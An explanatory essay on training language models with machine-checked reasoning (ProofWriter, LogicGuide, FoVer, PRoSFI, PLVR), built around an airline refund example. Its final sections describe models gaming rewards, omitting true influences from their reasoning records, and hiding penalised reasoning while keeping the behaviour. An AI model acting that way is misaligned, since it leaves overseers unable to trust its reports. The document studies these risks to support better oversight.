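One easy way to get checked reasoning is to have a program generate each problem together with its proof. The program writes facts and rules in logic, derives what follows from them, and translates everything into simple English sentences. Because the program derives the proofs itself, the correct ones are already known.

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, used five datasets of this kind, each with 100,000 questions. In one problem, Charlie is big and blue, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The model has to say whether Charlie is quiet and write a proof that refers to the facts and rules by their identifiers, much as the refund record does. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model with 11 billion parameters on 70% of the questions and tested it on 20%. These are the results for the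 dataset with the longest proofs:

| Steps needed | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 86.4% |

A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the known proofs. On the five-step questions, the model gave a right answer with a wrong proof about one time in eight, and checking only the answers would have missed all of these errors.

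A second version of the system learned only single steps. The model writes one new conclusion with its premises, a program adds the conclusion to the problem, and the cycle repeats until the model has nothing more to add. The program then looks for the answer among the conclusions. Tafjord and colleagues say these proofs represent the model's actual decisions. This is true of the links between steps, because the program builds the answer from them, but within a step the model still sees the whole problem and could use a fact it doesn't cite.

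Generated labels also depend on how the program treats missing facts. Under a closed-world assumption, the program treats anything the problem doesn't prove as false, whereas an open-world assumption leaves it unknown. Tafjord and colleagues made datasets of both kinds. The flawed refund record has no departure date, so even with the exception written into R1, a closed-world program would conclude that the flight does not leave within 7 days and label the full refund correct. An airline that generates training data from its policy should therefore use the open-world assumption for any fact that ought to be in the booking.

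A model may also learn only the kinds of inference that the generator uses. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, addressed this with a corpus called FLD (Formal Logic Deduction). It uses a set of rules from logical theory that can be combined over several steps to produce any other deduction rule. GPT-4 solved only half of the problems at the time, and models trained on FLD learned to reason more generally than models trained on earlier corpora. According to Kamoi and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Morishita's group found limited transfer from symbolic proofs to ordinary language until the group rewrote the proofs in English and changed the training method.

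### Keeping only the records that pass

A developer can also have a model write its own reasoning and then train it on the best examples. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method, a model attempts problems with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to right answers, and tries again. This works when a right answer is good evidence of right reasoning, as it usually is in arithmetic. With true-or-false questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, so many bad arguments end up in the training data.

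*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool called LogicGuide to filter these out. The model first translates the problem into logic. Whenever it starts a formal inference, a theorem-proving program lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the translated premises and earlier conclusions. Constrained decoding forces the model to choose one of these conclusions, which it then restates in English.

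Every formal inference is therefore valid given the translation, but the tool can't check that the translation is correct. In the experiments, translation errors mostly left the model unable to prove anything and rarely produced a wrong conclusion. They are riskier in a refund policy, because dropping the exception from R1 makes the wrong decision provable.

To test the training method, Poesia and colleagues had LLaMA 13B attempt 200 problems from PrOntoQA, the set of artificial category problems described earlier, and ran two rounds of training. They compared three ways of choosing the training examples:

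| Examples kept | Result on new problems |
|---|---|
| All right answers, without LogicGuide | No meaningful improvement |
| All right answers, with LogicGuide | From 72% to 80% correct after one round |
| Only right answers that the certified steps prove | Up to 86% correct |

The second group still contained some lucky guesses, because the model sometimes made a few valid inferences and then guessed the answer instead of deriving it. A filter therefore has to check each step and also confirm that the last conclusion in the record is the answer.

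The benefit carried over to ordinary English. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to artificial problems and tested it, without LogicGuide, on logic questions from law and business school entrance exams. The original model got 52.5% right. Training on its unguided solutions raised this to 58.3%, and training on its guided solutions raised it to 65%. Both trained models also answered in a new style. On one legal question, a trained model answered in a few short sentences, while the original wrote 132 words. Some of the gain may come from that change in style, and the models are too old for the percentages to be a good guide to current ones.

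A model may also reject a certified step. In one problem with deliberately odd rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam is a sheep. It then contradicted this by stating that Sam is a snake, and refused to continue.

### Training a model to check steps

LogicGuide discards records that fail. FoVer, a method from Kamoi and colleagues, keeps them because a PRM needs examples of wrong steps as well as right ones. It uses solver verdicts as the step labels.

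They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B solve problems from a later version of FLD, and Z3 checked each step. For school mathematics problems, Qwen also wrote proofs of the answers in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers ran it once per step to check every step. In each run, they replaced the justifications of all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. The final dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, with 20,000 from each kind of problem.

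In one of the logic problems, the model has 19 facts and must decide whether "not B" is true. The relevant part, with the labels, is:

```
fact6    not BA
fact7    if B, then not DC and not A
fact14   not A and not B

step 1   from fact7: if B, then not DC and not A     correct
step 2   from fact6: not B                           incorrect
```

The conclusion "not B" is true by fact14, but the model cited fact6, which is about a different symbol, BA. This solution would pass a check against an answer key, but the solver rejects the step because fact6 does not support it.

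Kamoi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same two models to mark each step "correct" or "incorrect". They first tested the models on ordinary mathematics solutions whose steps humans had labelled, measuring the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. This chance rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen, although the training data contained only formal problems.

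In practice, a PRM often has to pick the best of several solutions. For each question, a model wrote seven solutions and the PRM rated each one by its lowest-scoring step. These are the shares of chosen solutions that were correct, before and after training the PRM:

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic in English | 48.9% → 50.6% | 54.2% → 56.6% |
| Mathematics | 53.0% → 54.7% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
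| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Three BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |

The gains in mathematics and Llama's gains in the last two rows are statistically significant. Most are smaller than the improvement in spotting errors, partly because choosing well doesn't help when all seven solutions are right or all are wrong. In the last two rows, the new PRMs did at least as well as five existing ones trained on human labels or repeated sampling, which cost more to produce.

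More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because 10,000 labels worked about as well as 40,000 in a test with Llama. Mixing the two kinds of problem improved results on unfamiliar tasks, but a PRM trained only on logic scored 46.0% on one of the logic tests, against 41.2% for one trained on the mixture. An airline with enough labelled refund records might do best to train its step checker on those alone.

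### Rewarding the record itself

Chen and colleagues cut out the learned checker. In PRoSFI, the model writes its reasoning in prose followed by the JSON steps described earlier, and a solver's verdict on the steps sets the reward:

| Output | PRoSFI reward | Answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step passes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, at least one step fails | 0.3 | 1.0 |
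| Wrong answer in the right format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of artificial logic problems. Training took about 14 hours on eight graphics processors. For comparison, they trained the same model with the answer-only reward. Each test problem got 16 attempts:

| Training | Hard: correct | Hard: judged sound | Extra-hard: correct | Extra-hard: judged sound |
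|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | 91.31% | 21.97% | 86.96% | 11.87% |
| PRoSFI | 92.97% | 76.07% | 91.94% | 56.10% |

An attempt was sound if its answer was correct and its reasoning valid. Before training, the model got 46.0% of the hard problems right, and 9.0% of its attempts were sound. Training with the answer-only reward doubled the share of correct answers, but most of the reasoning was still defective. In one typical error, on a problem about someone called Miracle, the model went from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless" without using the problem's conditions for being selfless.

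PRoSFI removed most of these errors without reducing accuracy. It also helped on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in any training puzzle, 80.94% of attempts were sound, compared with 47.94% with the answer-only reward.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged soundness. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on only ten outputs from each method. They found it accurate, though slightly too strict with PRoSFI's outputs. Five of the ten PRoSFI outputs contained an invalid deduction, more than one would expect if 76% were sound, but ten is too small a sample to be conclusive.

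Second, the problems came with their premises already in formal language, which avoids most formalisation error.

Third, the two models differed in their prompts as well as their rewards. PRoSFI's prompt asked for small, explicit steps with named premises, and this alone may have improved the reasoning. Training a model to write the same records but rewarding it only for its answers would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the rewards.

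### A training group of eight

The gap between rewards of 0.3 and 1.0 matters because of how the training algorithm uses them. For each problem, the model writes eight responses, and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

```
advantage = (reward - group mean) / standard deviation of the group
```

A positive advantage makes a response more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose two of the eight responses are correct and fully verified, four are correct but have a step that fails, one is wrong and one is malformed:

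| Response | Number | PRoSFI: reward | PRoSFI: advantage | Answer-only: reward | Answer-only: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, verified | 2 | 1.0 | +1.65 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Correct, not verified | 4 | 0.3 | −0.32 | 1.0 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.1 | −0.88 | 0.1 | −1.61 |
| Malformed | 1 | 0 | −1.16 | 0 | −1.85 |

With PRoSFI, the rewards add up to 3.3, so the mean is about 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.36. The four unverified responses fall just below the mean, so the algorithm makes them less likely. With the answer-only reward, the mean is about 0.76, and the algorithm reinforces the same four responses as strongly as the verified ones.

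A response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. If all six correct responses had failed verification, they would have had an advantage of +0.56 under PRoSFI too. If one of the six passes, the advantage of the other five drops to −0.09. A model that can't yet write valid records therefore first learns to get the answer right, and training begins to encourage valid records once some of its responses pass verification.

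Every step in a response gets the same advantage, so if one step out of seven fails, training also discourages the six good ones. Lean can give finer feedback because it marks which proof commands are sound and where the first error occurs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim, 2026) combines these marks with a reward for the complete proof. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), the model receives the checker's verdicts while it is still working, so it can revise its reasoning before it answers.

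### Contracts for single steps

Most steps in office work have no full logical specification, but a program can still test some of their properties. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes PLVR, a method that uses such tests to learn a program around the main model, which stays unchanged. The program combines ten kinds of step, six of which contain small models fine-tuned for that one operation. Each step has a contract that its output must meet. For example, a step that orders tasks must return every task exactly once and place each task after the ones it depends on.

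A broken contract shows which step failed and supplies a training target for the small model that performs it. The refund policy could have contracts too. The step that reads the departure date would have to return text that appears word for word in the booking. The step that applies the policy would have to return one result for each clause on a fixed list, so skipping clause 2 would break the contract.

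Bhat distinguishes contracts that guarantee a property from those that only catch some errors. A program can fully verify that a list of tasks is in a permitted order. But it can only partly test whether the list covers everything the customer asked for, so an output can satisfy that contract and still be wrong.

On a programming benchmark and a test of customer-service agents, models of about 30 billion parameters with PLVR beat models trained with reinforcement learning by 27.8 points on average. Bhat works for CoreThink AI, the company behind the method, and compared it with models that other groups had already published, not with models trained for the comparison. PLVR's small models bring the total to about 57 billion parameters, more than some of the competitors have. The small models learned from roughly 19,000 synthetic examples, and adapting the program to a new task took about 100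 more. The results are promising, but they don't isolate the value of the contracts, because both versions in Bhat's main ablation had contracts and differed only in the search for a good program.

### Faulty labels

A solver labels a step based on the formulas it receives, which can be absurd. One problem in FoVer's dataset asks for Simon's age in 2010. Qwen's translation sets this equal to his current age plus (2010 − 2022 + 2005), which makes him more than 2,000 years old. A proof step that repeats this expression has the label "correct" because it follows from the translated problem. This does little harm to a PRM that sees the same formulas during training, but it would do much more if the PRM saw the airline's policy in English with labels based on a bad translation.

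A valid step can also be useless. Step 1 in the logic example above counts as correct, but it only restates fact7. Under PRoSFI, a model can pad its record with valid but irrelevant steps and still earn the full reward. A program can find these steps by following the pointers back from the final conclusion and listing the steps it never reaches.

FoVer checks each step separately, assuming that the earlier steps are right. This helps to locate mistakes, but it can miss a supposition that the model never withdraws. Kamoi and colleagues give an example in which a solution assumes the claim it has to prove, yet every step passes. They left problems that involve suppositions out of their dataset and propose checking the complete solution as well.

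Labels from a solver can also make a PRM too strict. Kamoi and colleagues' Llama PRM lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which didn't affect the answer. The same kind of rounding caused half of the medical records to fail an arithmetic query.

Step labels apply only to steps that exist, and for a refund policy this is their most serious fault. If R1 lacks its exception, the single step in the flawed refund record is valid and gets the label "correct". A model trained on thousands of such labels would learn to leave out the departure date. The airline therefore needs to label each record as a whole, according to whether it covers every clause.

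### Training on records and relying on them

Developers want records to be correct and to show what influenced the model, but training for correctness can make records worse at showing influence. Suppose a model grants a refund partly because the passenger is furious. An honest record would list the passenger's anger as a premise, but no clause makes anger grounds for a refund, so the solver would reject the step. If the refund is the right decision, the honest record earns 0.3. A record that cites only clause 1 and the dates earns 1.0, even if the same anger influenced the decision. Training then makes records that omit the anger more common without making the model less sensitive to it.

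A better record after training may therefore mean that the model now reasons from the policy, or that it has learned what an acceptable record looks like. PRoSFI's results give some support to the first explanation, because the judge of soundness preferred the new reasoning even though its ratings were not used in the reward. But the judge could rate only what the model wrote. When Somov and colleagues trained a model to follow edited records, its answers to fact-checking questions matched its own records more often, but it was no more likely to follow an edit.

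The risk grows when the model has some control over the check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that rewards become easier to exploit as they rest on less independent evidence. A solver that uses formulas written by the airline's staff is fairly independent of the model. If the model translates the policy itself and is rewarded when its steps pass, it can gain by leaving out an exception that would make them fail. Rewards can mislead even when the verifier is sound. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model soon learned to raise its reward, which included partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification. Later in training, it showed signs of overfitting to its training problems. The paper concludes that a rising reward need not mean progress on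 the original task.

There is also evidence that models penalised for what they write in free-text reasoning can learn to leave it out while continuing the behaviour it described. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides reasoning text from the automated graders that score its models during training. Graders without access to the reasoning can't reward a model for making it look better. Training still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer, so hiding the text reduces the pressure on the reasoning but doesn't remove it.

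An airline could apply the same division to its own system, sending the checker the record but not the prose before it. Training the record is less worrying if a separate program calculates the refund from it, because the payment then depends on the record. The prose would remain available for monitoring, though a habit learned from writing records could still spread to it.

OpenAI has also worked on "confessions", separate statements that a model makes after its answer about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the answer. In the refund case, the model could produce a tidy record for the passenger and then report that the tone of the message had influenced it, without losing reward for the record. This removes the penalty on honesty that a solver creates. But somebody still has to work out which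 confessions are true to reward them. A model may also not know what influenced it, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in an addition it had done another way.

Whichever of these an airline uses, it should keep some tests out of training. If it never rewards the model for giving calm and furious passengers the same decision, comparing their decisions will still be informative once the records are flawless.
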